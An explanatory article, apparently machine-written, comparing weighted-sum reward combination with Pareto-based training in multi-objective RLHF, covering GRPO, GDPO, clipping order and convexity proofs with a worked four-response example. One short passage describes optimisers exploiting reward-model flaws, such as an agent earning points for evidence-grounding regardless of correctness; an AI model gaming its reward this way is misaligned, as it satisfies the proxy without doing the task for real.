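# Pareto-based policy training versus a single combined reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback

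## Reward vectors, weighted sums and Pareto dominance

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores that stand in for human judgement. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict those comparisons, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. In its simplest form, RLHF gives each response one score. But developers usually want responses to have several qualities, such as being helpful, harmless and concise, and improving one often makes another worse.

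The common practice is to weight the separate scores, add them up and train on the total. Pareto-based training uses a weaker comparison called Pareto dominance, in which one alternative beats another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The two approaches sometimes lead to the same model, and explaining when they do requires terms from reinforcement learning and optimisation.

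### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response to every prompt. In the training loop Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser uses the scores to adjust the policy's parameters. The loop then repeats with new responses from the adjusted policy.

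The reward model is trained on human comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, used people's choices of the best of four responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, used labellers' rankings of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The standard way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues set out in detail in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). It puts the probability that people prefer response y to response z at σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. This probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as r(y) − r(z) grows. Training picks the scores that make the recorded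 choices most probable.

Only differences between scores enter that formula, so a learned score has no natural zero. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the choices the reward model predicts. The 2019 experiments set the scores by convention to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's output. This causes no problem with one reward, but with several, the comparisons don't determine how much harmlessness one unit of helpfulness is worth.

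A reward model is also only a proxy for what people want, and an optimiser that pushes hard enough will find the places where the proxy is wrong. Among the failures that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists are repeated text, sudden switches of language and readable mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians who introduced the measure). It charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The optimiser then maximises the average, over prompts x and the policy's own responses y, of

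r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the policy, π₀ the reference model and β the price of deviation. The charge on a response is large when the policy has made it much more probable than the reference model did. As Wang and colleagues note, the penalty grows without limit if the policy puts probability on text that the reference model regards as impossible, and this rules out many degenerate outputs. Most RLHF implementations still use some version of this penalty in 2026, though Lambert observes that many developers who train models for mathematical and logical reasoning have switched it off.

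The policy update multiplies the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely by a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting the baseline makes the update much less noisy and, provided the baseline does not depend on the response, leaves the expected update unchanged.

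Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a further model to predict it, and that model is typically about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, avoids the extra model. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. The advantage of response i is

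Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Every token in a response receives the same advantage. The KL penalty is a separate term in the training objective, so the advantage depends only on the scores. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used groups of 64 responses and a KL coefficient β of 0.04. *OR Else* (2026) interprets a positive advantage as a score above the group mean and a negative one as a score below it. When all the responses in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

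GRPO in this form needs exactly one score per response. A developer who has three must do something with them first.

### Where several rewards come from

Some developers collect separate preference labels for different objectives. In a 2022 study by the AI company Anthropic, summarised by Wang and colleagues, crowdworkers compared responses for helpfulness in one dataset and for harmlessness in another. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful of two responses. The two datasets conflicted so sharply that a preference model trained on only one did worse than chance on the other. Anthropic still found that a single model could learn both objectives from the combined data, so a conflict between objectives does not by itself require separate scores. Safe RLHF, a later method, uses one model to score a response's benefit and another to score its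 harm.

A reward model can also have several outputs. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, describes models with one shared body and a separate output head for each objective. The paper also describes ArmoRM, a more elaborate design in which a gating network weights the objectives according to the prompt. Paunova estimates that the separate labels these outputs need cost two to three times as much as a single overall preference, but cites no measurement for the figure.

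Other rewards need no human labels, because a program can check the response. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned first from automatic checks on whether the answer was right, whether the output followed the required format and whether it stayed in one language. A later training stage added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used two automatic rewards to train models to call external tools. The format reward is 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 depending on how well the tool names and parameters match a known solution.

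### Combining the scores, or comparing them as they are

The list of separate scores that one response receives is its reward vector. With k rewards it is (r₁, r₂, …, rₖ), and with helpfulness and harmlessness it is a pair of numbers. A scalarisation is any rule that turns a reward vector into one number. By far the most common is the weighted sum,

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

with weights that are zero or positive and not all zero. Multiplying every weight by the same positive factor changes no ranking, so the weights may as well add up to 1. With two rewards that leaves one choice, w for the first and 1 − w for the second. Liu and colleagues describe this as the ordinary way to use GRPO with several rewards: add the scores, with or without weights, and compute the advantage from the sum.

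A reward's weight does not always reflect its influence. In the tool-calling task just described, the largest possible gap in correctness is six times that in format, so equal weights give the two rewards very unequal influence. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting written music into programs, notes more generally that a reward with high variance can dominate both the sum and the advantage, even when the other rewards carry substantial weight. Liu and colleagues still sum the rewards, but first normalise each one separately within the group to remove differences in spread.

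Scalarisations can also be nonlinear. One option is to multiply the scores, so that a very low score on any of them pulls down the combined reward. Another is to make a reward conditional. Liu and colleagues test a rule that counts an easy reward only if a harder one has reached a threshold.

Dominance compares reward vectors without combining their entries. One vector dominates another if it is at least as high in every dimension and higher in at least one. Two responses are incomparable if each scores higher than the other in at least one dimension. A response is non-dominated if no other candidate response to the same prompt has a reward vector that dominates its own.

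A weighted sum never contradicts Pareto dominance if all the weights are positive. When one vector dominates another, the difference between their weighted sums is a total of non-negative terms, at least one of them positive, so the dominating vector has the higher sum. (A zero weight allows a tie when the dominating vector is better only in that dimension.) The two methods therefore differ only on incomparable pairs, which dominance leaves unranked and a weighted sum ranks or ties, depending on the weights.

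Unlike a weighted sum, Pareto dominance depends only on which of two responses scores higher in each dimension, so any rescaling that preserves the order within each dimension leaves it unchanged. This is useful for learned rewards, whose scales are partly a matter of convention. However, dominance ignores the size of the differences. If one response is much more helpful than another but very slightly less harmless, neither dominates, and the same is true if it is very slightly more helpful but much less harmless.

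The same definitions apply to policies, with expected rewards replacing the scores of a single response. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy dominates its vector of expected rewards, and the Pareto frontier is the set of these vectors for all Pareto-optimal policies. Non-dominated responses do not guarantee a Pareto-optimal policy, or vice versa.

A point is supported if it is best, ties included, under at least one non-negative weighted sum, so a developer could in principle put it first by choosing the right weights. On a plot with one reward on each axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and raising the sum moves the line outwards. The best point is the last one the line touches. A non-dominated point can still be unsupported if it sits in a dent between its neighbours, where no such line touches it last.

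### Four responses to one prompt

An invented example illustrates the dent. Someone asks a model how to clear a badly blocked drain, and the model samples four responses, each scored between 0 and 1 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Response A is a full answer that includes a hazardous step, B is a flat refusal, C gives partial but safer advice, and D is a poorer version of C. The table shows the reward vectors and the weighted sums for three values of w, the weight on helpfulness.

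| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at w = 0.2 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full answer, hazardous step | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B: flat refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C: partial, safer answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D: poorer version of C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

C dominates D because it scores higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. From most to least helpful, the other comparisons give the order A, C, B, and the order for harmlessness is the reverse. A, B and C are therefore pairwise incomparable, and all three are non-dominated.

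Yet no weighted sum ranks C first. For any w between 0 and 1, A scores w, B scores 1 − w and C scores 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w), which is always 0.4. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, the larger of them is at least 0.5. Either A or B therefore beats C by at least 0.1, so C is unsupported. A developer who thinks the partial answer is the right one cannot rank it first by changing w. At w = 0.5, the setting that looks most like a compromise, C ranks third, behind both A and B.

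A response with middling scores can still rank first under a weighted sum. If C scored (0.6, 0.6), it would do so for every w strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. Other scalarisations can rank C first even with its original scores. Multiplying the two scores, for example, gives A and B 0 and C 0.16. The weighted-sum result also depends on the scale of the scores. Replacing each score with its square root raises C to roughly (0.63, 0.63), which puts it first at w = 0.5, although the dominance relations among the four responses do not change.

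If the four responses form one GRPO group, the ranking affects training through the group-relative advantage. The scores of A and B always add up to 1, so the group mean is (1 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.425 for every w, and C is always below it. At w = 0.5, the advantages are about 0.90 for both A and B, −0.30 for C and −1.51 for D. The update therefore makes the hazardous answer and the refusal more likely and the partial answer less likely, even though no response in the group dominates the partial answer.

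The sign of C's advantage depends on the other responses in the group. If the group contains three copies of D instead of one, the mean reward drops to about 0.38 and C's advantage becomes positive. But training also makes D rarer, and as D disappears from the groups, the mean rises back above C's reward.

Unlike a weighted sum, Pareto dominance ranks only one pair in this group. It places C above D, and that preference holds under all positive weights. It gives no reason to choose among A, B and C, so it doesn't justify pushing C down in favour of A or B. A training method still needs a rule for handling these three responses.

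## Where in training the reward vector becomes one number

A developer can reduce the reward vector to a single number at several stages, from before training, when a person picks the better of two answers, to after training, when a program picks which of several finished answers to return. Re-scalarisation means keeping the rewards separate for part of this process and combining them into one number later. Whether the delay produces a different model depends on what happens to the scores before they are combined.

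### From the annotator's verdict to the finished answer

The reward vector can become one number as early as annotation, when an annotator gives an overall verdict. Someone who picks between two answers to the drain question has already weighed helpfulness against harmlessness, but the dataset records only the pick. A reward model trained on such picks learns whatever mixture of priorities the annotators had. A developer who later wants more caution needs new labels, because the old ones don't show whether an answer was rejected as useless or as dangerous.

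When each objective has its own labels, the scores are combined at the reward model. A model with one output per objective needs a rule to combine those outputs. ArmoRM's gating network, for example, can give harmlessness more weight for a question about drain chemicals than for a request for a poem. Its weights depend on the prompt and not on the response, so within any one GRPO group the combined score is still a weighted sum with fixed weights. The individual scores remain available for inspection. Paunova lists other rules that could be used here, including a strict priority order among the objectives and a hierarchy in which a safety score overrides the rest.

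The rewards can next be added either before normalisation, as in ordinary GRPO, or after it, as in GDPO. Adding them afterwards preserves how each response compares with the group on each reward, which the total alone doesn't show.

A developer can also keep the rewards separate until the gradient step, then combine their gradients. A reward's gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises that reward fastest. Computing one gradient per reward takes more computation, but it lets the developer check whether two rewards require opposite changes to the same parameters, and it allows the gradients to be combined by rules other than addition.

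The last point at which the reward vector can become one number is after training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward models score each one, and a program returns the answer that ranks first. The reward weights can then differ from one request to the next, but each returned answer requires generating and scoring several. Because the program has the full reward vectors, it can also use a rule that no weighted sum reproduces. For instance, multiplying the scores would return the partial answer C from the four-response example.

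### Moving a weighted sum changes nothing by itself

For fixed weights, the expected rewards obey a simple identity:

∇ E[w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ] = w₁ ∇E[r₁] + … + wₖ ∇E[rₖ],

where E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The gradient of the expected weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the separate gradients, because averaging and differentiating are both linear operations. Each sampled response contributes its score times the direction that makes it more likely, and it makes no difference whether one adds the scores before multiplying by that direction or after. Subtracting the group mean is linear too, since the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. The KL penalty is a single extra term that doesn't depend on how the rewards are combined.

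With fixed weights, combining the rewards later changes the update only if a non-linear step comes in between. Normalising is non-linear because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the scores. Clipping, filtering and taking a maximum are also non-linear. For example, the highest helpfulness score among the four responses is A's 1, and the highest harmlessness score is B's 1. The average of these two maxima is 1, but no response has a weighted sum above 0.5 at equal weights.

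A method's claim to keep the rewards separate therefore reveals little until one has found the non-linear step.

### Normalising before adding

GDPO's non-linear step is dividing by each reward's own standard deviation. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first response fails on both rewards, the summed rewards are (0, 1) when the second passes on one and (0, 2) when it passes on both.

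GRPO subtracts the mean, which leaves ±0.5 in the first case and ±1 in the second. It then divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.7071 in the first case and 1.4142 in the second, so both groups have advantages of ±0.7071. A response that passes on two rewards is therefore reinforced no more strongly than a response that passes on one. These figures use the sample standard deviation. The population version, used for the four-response example earlier, gives ±1 in both cases.

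GDPO normalises each reward before adding them together. In the (0, 1) group, one reward contributes ±0.7071 and the other contributes nothing because it is the same for both responses. In the (0, 2) group, both contribute ±0.7071, so the total is ±1.4142. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, makes the more general point that, with the rest of the group fixed, GRPO gives the same advantage to any two reward vectors with the same weighted sum, whereas separate normalisation usually gives them different advantages.

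Summing rewards before normalizing them is also a problem when the rewards conflict, because the sum hardly varies if one reward rises as the other falls. GRPO then divides by a small standard deviation, which *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) says amplifies noise into disproportionately large advantages. For example, two responses with reward vectors (1, 0) and (0, 0.98) have sums that differ by only 0.02, yet GRPO gives them advantages of ±0.7071, as it would for any two unequal sums. GDPO normalizes each reward before summing, so the two rewards cancel and both advantages are zero.

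Normalising each reward separately doesn't always preserve the distinctions it is meant to preserve. Liu and colleagues consider three responses whose first rewards are (1, 1, 0) and whose second rewards are (0, 0, 1). The rewards sum to 1 for every response, so GRPO gives them all zero advantage. The paper presents this as a case where GDPO would yield non-zero advantages. But although each reward's own advantages are non-zero, the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for every response.

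Written out, GDPO's advantage before its last step is

w₁(r₁ − m₁)/s₁ + … + wₖ(rₖ − mₖ)/sₖ,

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of reward i in the group. Within a group this is still a weighted sum, with weights wᵢ/sᵢ instead of wᵢ. The effective weights change from prompt to prompt, and a reward on which the responses seldom differ gains influence when they do. In a group of 16 responses, a pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 if eight pass and about 0.24 if only one does, so the same nominal weight counts roughly twice as much in the second case.

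The last step divides every advantage in the batch by a common number, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The advantages keep their relative sizes. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a different divisor that accounts for correlations between the rewards, and notes that this divisor rescales the whole batch by the same positive factor. Still, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without the division step.

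### What GDPO's experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on tool calling for 100 steps, sampling four responses per question, and repeated each run five times. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. Its share of correctly formatted outputs was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO in accuracy and 0.6 points higher in format.

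They also ran GRPO on the smaller model without dividing by the standard deviation. This makes the calculation purely linear, so adding the rewards before or after centring gives identical advantages. Accuracy was 29.3%, and no outputs had the correct format, probably because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward in this task and the linear version doesn't correct for the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether a larger fixed weight on format would have worked as well as GDPO.

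In the mathematics experiments, models received one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Three models trained for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, the benchmark of the five where each model most often exceeded the length limit before training.

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Over-long answers before training | GRPO | GDPO |
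|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods cut answer length drastically and left the models less accurate on AIME than before training, though GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO. Across all five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten of fifteen comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie, so the paper's statement that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO is too strong for accuracy. The statement is better supported for length, since GDPO's share of over-long answers was never higher than GRPO's.

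In coding, with rewards for passing tests and for staying short, GDPO raised the pass rate on all four benchmarks by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer over-long answers.

### Leaving out responses on which the rewards disagree

GDPO still adds positive and negative advantages for the same response, so they can cancel. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main remaining problem. Its hard filter drops a response from the update if it has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. An advantage of zero counts as neutral.

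A response that is kept and has a positive total is therefore at least as good as the group average on every reward and better on at least one, which means its reward vector dominates the vector of group means. For these responses, positive weights affect the size of the update but can't reverse its direction.

The softer version of the filter measures how much of the signal survives the addition. With Aᵢ for the advantage on reward i, it computes

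|w₁A₁ + … + wₖAₖ| / (|w₁A₁| + … + |wₖAₖ|)

and keeps the response if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The ratio is 1 when all the advantages agree in sign and 0 when they cancel exactly. With two equally weighted rewards that disagree, a threshold of 0.5 keeps the response only if one advantage is more than three times the size of the other. In either version, the method also multiplies the update for each prompt by the fraction of its responses that survived.

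The four-response example shows what the filter does to a group with no clear winner. The table uses equal weights.

| Response | GRPO advantage | Helpfulness advantage | Harmlessness advantage | GDPO total before the batch step | Hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full answer, hazardous step | 0.90 | 1.58 | −1.17 | 0.41 | Drops |
| B: flat refusal | 0.90 | −1.17 | 1.58 | 0.41 | Drops |
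| C: partial, safer answer | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.14 | Keeps |
| D: poorer version of C | −1.51 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.69 | Keeps |

The GDPO totals are the GRPO advantages multiplied by a constant, because helpfulness and harmlessness have the same spread in this group. Normalising first therefore doesn't help C. The hard filter removes the direct push towards the hazardous answer and the refusal, but it keeps C and D, which are at least slightly below average on each reward, and makes both less likely. The probability they lose goes to other responses, possibly A and B. The filter penalises C even though C is non-dominated, because it compares C with an average that no actual response needs to match.

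Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the method on API-Bank, a tool-use benchmark, and averaged the results over five runs. With rewards for correctness and for longer reasoning, the hard filter beat the better of GRPO and GDPO by 1.3 to 1.7 points of accuracy on each of three models. The hard filter's standard deviations across runs were 1.6 to 5 points, about as large as these gains or larger. GDPO scored below GRPO on two of the three models in this setting, which is a useful check on GDPO's original results. With a third reward for format, GDPO beat GRPO on all three models and the softer filter scored highest. On Llama 3.1 8B, the softer filter scored 62.8%, compared with 60.7% for GDPO and 56.9% for GRPO.

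In the same paper's test with usefulness and harmlessness rewards, Qwen2.5-7B's average score was 5.43 with GRPO, 5.60 with GDPO and 5.70 with the hard filter. The filter improved on GDPO in both dimensions on all three prompt sets. The scores came from the same reward models used in training, so they show better optimisation of those rewards, but not necessarily answers that people would prefer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, object that whether the filter keeps a response depends on which others happen to be in its group, and that it discards useful responses.

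### Adding after the clip

Clipping is the other non-linear step that recent work exploits. PPO and GRPO usually make several parameter updates from one batch of responses, and the policy drifts away from the one that generated them. For each action (a token, in a language model), let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clipped objective is

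min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where A is the advantage and clip confines ρ to the stated range. Once an action with a positive advantage has become more than 1 + ε times as likely, it gets no further push upwards. If its advantage is negative, the downward push remains. Below 1 − ε the roles are reversed.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) separates early from late scalarisation by whether the weighted sum comes before or after clipping. Early scalarisation adds the weighted advantages and clips once. Late scalarisation, which is part of the paper's D³PO method, clips the objective for each reward and then takes the weighted sum. A mid-stage version normalises each advantage, adds them and clips once, which is essentially GDPO's order.

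Early and late scalarisation provably give identical gradients while the probability ratio ρ stays within the clipping range. Outside that range, the gradients can differ only if the advantages have conflicting signs.

In their example, two equally weighted objectives have advantages of +1 and −0.9, so the weighted total is +0.05. If ρ has risen above 1 + ε, early scalarisation clips this positive total and the gradient is zero. Late scalarisation clips the +1 but keeps the −0.9, so the gradient is −0.45 times the gradient of ρ, which makes the action less likely again.

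In this region, late scalarisation pushes against the action even though the weighted total still slightly favours it. Ambadkar and colleagues regard this as preserving a learning signal that early scalarisation destroys, but it also means the method no longer follows the weighted sum. Instead, it holds back actions that have already become much more likely and that one of the rewards opposes.

The paper also reports that early scalarisation can cancel 60–65% of the total size of the advantages. That figure overstates what late weighting can recover, because within the clipping range late weighting adds the same opposing terms, and they cancel just as much.

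The experiments trained simulated robots with two objectives each, such as speed and low energy use, and gave the policy the desired weights as an input. Ambadkar and colleagues compared the resulting sets of trade-offs by hypervolume, the volume of reward space that a set dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. On the humanoid robot, early, mid-stage and late scalarisation reached 1.50, 2.67 and 3.76 (in units of 100,000), averaged over five random seeds. The figures were 1.53, 1.60 and 1.91 on the four-legged robot, and 1.23, 1.25 and 1.30 on the one-legged hopper, where the difference was within the variation between seeds.

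These policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. On the first update after sampling, ρ is exactly 1 for every token, so clipping can't bind. GDPO's tool-calling runs split each batch of 512 prompts into four parts, so early and late scalarisation could differ only from the second part onwards. The size of the difference would depend on how often clipping then binds on tokens with conflicting advantages.

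### What separate scores make possible, and the exchange they leave in place

Even when combining the scores later doesn't change the update, keeping them separate lets a developer monitor each one. In the GDPO mathematics runs, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell, and a single total could have hidden the drop. A developer can also change the weights and retrain without collecting new labels.

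Changing the weights doesn't always change the behaviour. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of over-long answers barely changed. It rose clearly only at 0.25. The model learned to keep answers short first at almost any weight, because that was much easier than getting them right.

Re-scalarisation also lets a gain on one reward offset a loss on another, which is the main difference between a weighted sum and dominance. Under GDPO, response A's 1.58 on helpfulness outweighs its −1.17 on harmlessness, so training makes the hazardous answer more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training tool-using agents, describes the same weakness in an ordinary reward sum, where the model earned points for grounding its answers in evidence whether or not they were correct.

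One remedy is to change the combination rule. When Liu and colleagues counted the length reward only for correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its level before training, but the share of over-long answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The 4.6-point accuracy gain exceeds the 2.9-point gap between GDPO and GRPO under the original reward, so the choice of rule mattered more here than the point of normalisation.

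OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a rule that combines a helpfulness score, from 0 to 1, and a safety score into a single reward before the policy update. A plainly unsafe response has a safety score of zero and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe but unhelpful response also scores low, but the policy can still earn a high reward on a restricted request by offering a safe alternative, which counts as indirect helpfulness.

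Other recent papers describe plain weighted sums. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) sums four rewards, covering visual focus, helpfulness, format and a task-specific score that includes safety, with weights that put them on comparable scales so that none dominates. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a recipe for multi-step tool use, reports weights of 0.5 for each of two main components and 0.15, 0.2 and 0.1 for three auxiliary ones. It keeps the auxiliary weights small to avoid suppressing exploration early in training, and uses the same values for four models from two families.

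Developers can also set priorities through the mix of training tasks. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a single judge scores responses to both harmful and harmless requests, and safety tasks make up a fixed 5% of the data for the model that teaches safe behaviour. By the linearity identity, that share acts as a weight on the safety reward in the overall average, even though no formula adds that reward to the others. The safety tasks contain one harmless request for every five harmful ones, and this ratio likewise sets how much unnecessary refusals count relative to unsafe answers. With the same safety training, a larger version of the teaching model made nearly half as many unnecessary refusals but did worse at refusing harmful requests.

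## When a weighted sum can reach every Pareto-optimal policy

No weighted sum ranks response C first in the four-response example, and papers on multi-objective training often conclude from such cases that weighted sums miss part of the Pareto frontier. In *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021) call it a "fundamental limitation" that a weighted sum cannot find solutions where the frontier curves inward. Ambadkar and colleagues likewise say that weighted sums can reach only the frontier's convex regions.

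The claim that a weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal options holds for single responses, but not for unrestricted policies that may choose among responses at random, as language models normally do. Each Pareto-optimal policy of this kind maximizes some non-negative weighted sum of the rewards. The proof is short, but it relies on conditions that actual training may not meet.

### Why random choice fills the dents

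For a single prompt, a policy gives each response y a probability π(y), and its expected reward vector is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all responses, which is linear in the probabilities. If two policies have expected reward vectors v and v′, following the first with probability t and the second otherwise gives tv + (1 − t)v′. The set of achievable vectors therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, so it is convex. Averaging over prompts is also linear, so the set is convex for a full dataset too.

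In the four-response example, the achievable set is a triangle with corners at A, B and D, and C lies inside it. Choosing A and B half the time each earns (0.5, 0.5), which beats C's (0.4, 0.4) on both rewards. A policy that always returns C is therefore not Pareto-optimal, so leaving it out of the weighted-sum solutions doesn't leave a gap in the frontier.

A language model that generates one token at a time can produce the same distribution over complete responses as picking one of two policies at random before the first token. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a construction. At each step, the combined policy averages the two policies' next-token probabilities, weighting each policy by its chance of being picked times the probability it gave to the text so far. For example, once a response has opened with the words of a refusal, the policy that tends to refuse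 gets nearly all the weight.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits the convexity result for reinforcement learning to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* (Lu, Herman and Yu, ICLR 2023). Qiu and colleagues add that with finitely many states and actions, the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026), which uses only weighted sums, also cites Lu, Herman and Yu's result.

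### From convexity to weights

Let V be the achievable set and v the expected reward vector of a Pareto-optimal policy. No vector in V is higher than v in every dimension, because it would dominate v. So the set of differences v′ − v, for all v′ in V, has no point in common with the set of vectors whose entries are all positive. Both sets are convex, and the separating hyperplane theorem states that a flat surface can always be placed between two convex sets that don't overlap. In this case it supplies weights w, not all zero, such that

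w · (v′ − v) ≤ 0 for every v′ in V, and w · d ≥ 0 for every d whose entries are all positive.

The dot stands for the weighted sum. The inequality for d rules out negative weights, because if wᵢ were negative, a d with a very large i-th entry would make w · d negative. The inequality for v′ means that no achievable vector has a higher weighted sum than v, as the claim requires.

Conversely, any policy that maximises a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal if all the weights are positive, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. If a weight is zero, the policy is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy is strictly better on every reward. Qiu and colleagues give an example with five actions and two rewards, in which one action scores (0.8, 0.7) and another (0.8, 0.2). If all the weight is on the first reward, these two actions tie, and an optimiser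 may return the second, which loses 0.5 of the second reward without gaining any of the first. Similarly, if a developer set the weight on harmlessness to zero, an optimiser could choose the hazardous one of two equally helpful answers.

When the achievable set is a polytope, as it is with finitely many prompts and a limit on response length, every Pareto-optimal v maximises a weighted sum in which all the weights are positive. Grand-Clément proves this by maximising the plain sum of the rewards over the achievable set, subject to the condition that no reward falls below its value in v. Because v is Pareto-optimal, it is the only achievable vector that meets this condition. Linear programming duality then gives a non-negative multiplier for each reward's lower limit, and v is best under weights equal to one plus these multipliers. A curved frontier can require zero weights. On a round disc,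 the highest point is Pareto-optimal, but it is best only when the vertical direction has all the weight.

### Ties, and how the KL penalty removes them

"Best under some weights" allows ties, and in the four-response example almost every policy on the frontier is best only in a tie. The Pareto-optimal policies are the mixes of A and B. With weights (0.6, 0.4) on helpfulness and harmlessness, the best policy returns A every time. With equal weights, every mix of A and B scores 0.5, so the objective does not favour an even split over nine refusals in ten. A developer who tried many values of w would get only refusals when w is below 0.5, only hazardous answers when it is above 0.5, and an arbitrary mix when it is exactly 0.5. Qiu and colleagues make the same point with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), and conclude that weighted sums give poor control even where they cover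 the whole frontier.

The KL penalty changes this. For one prompt, the penalised objective is the average over the policy's responses of

w · r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where π₀ is the reference model. Its maximum has an exact form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( w · r(y) / β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for w · r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β · KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. KL(π, π*), the average of log(π/π*) over the policy's responses, is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximum.

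The next table applies the formula to the four responses with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each response a probability of 0.25.

| Weights on helpfulness, harmlessness | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(D) | Expected rewards | Best policy without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.147 | 0.054 | (0.474, 0.474) | Any mix of A and B |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.598 | 0.220 | 0.133 | 0.049 | (0.666, 0.288) | Always A |
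| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.757 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.038 | (0.810, 0.155) | Always A |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.973 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.007 | (0.982, 0.012) | Always A |

Each pair of weights now gives one policy, and small changes in the weights give intermediate trade-offs. The partial answer C also keeps some probability because the reference model gave it some.

An even split between A and B still has rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which dominate the (0.474, 0.474) in the first row. But the split is further from the reference model. Its KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, so the penalty is 0.069 and the penalised score is 0.431. The policy in the table has a divergence of about 0.21, which gives a penalty of 0.021 and a penalised score of 0.453. It is Pareto-optimal when the KL penalty is subtracted from each reward. On the raw rewards, only policies further from the reference model can dominate it.

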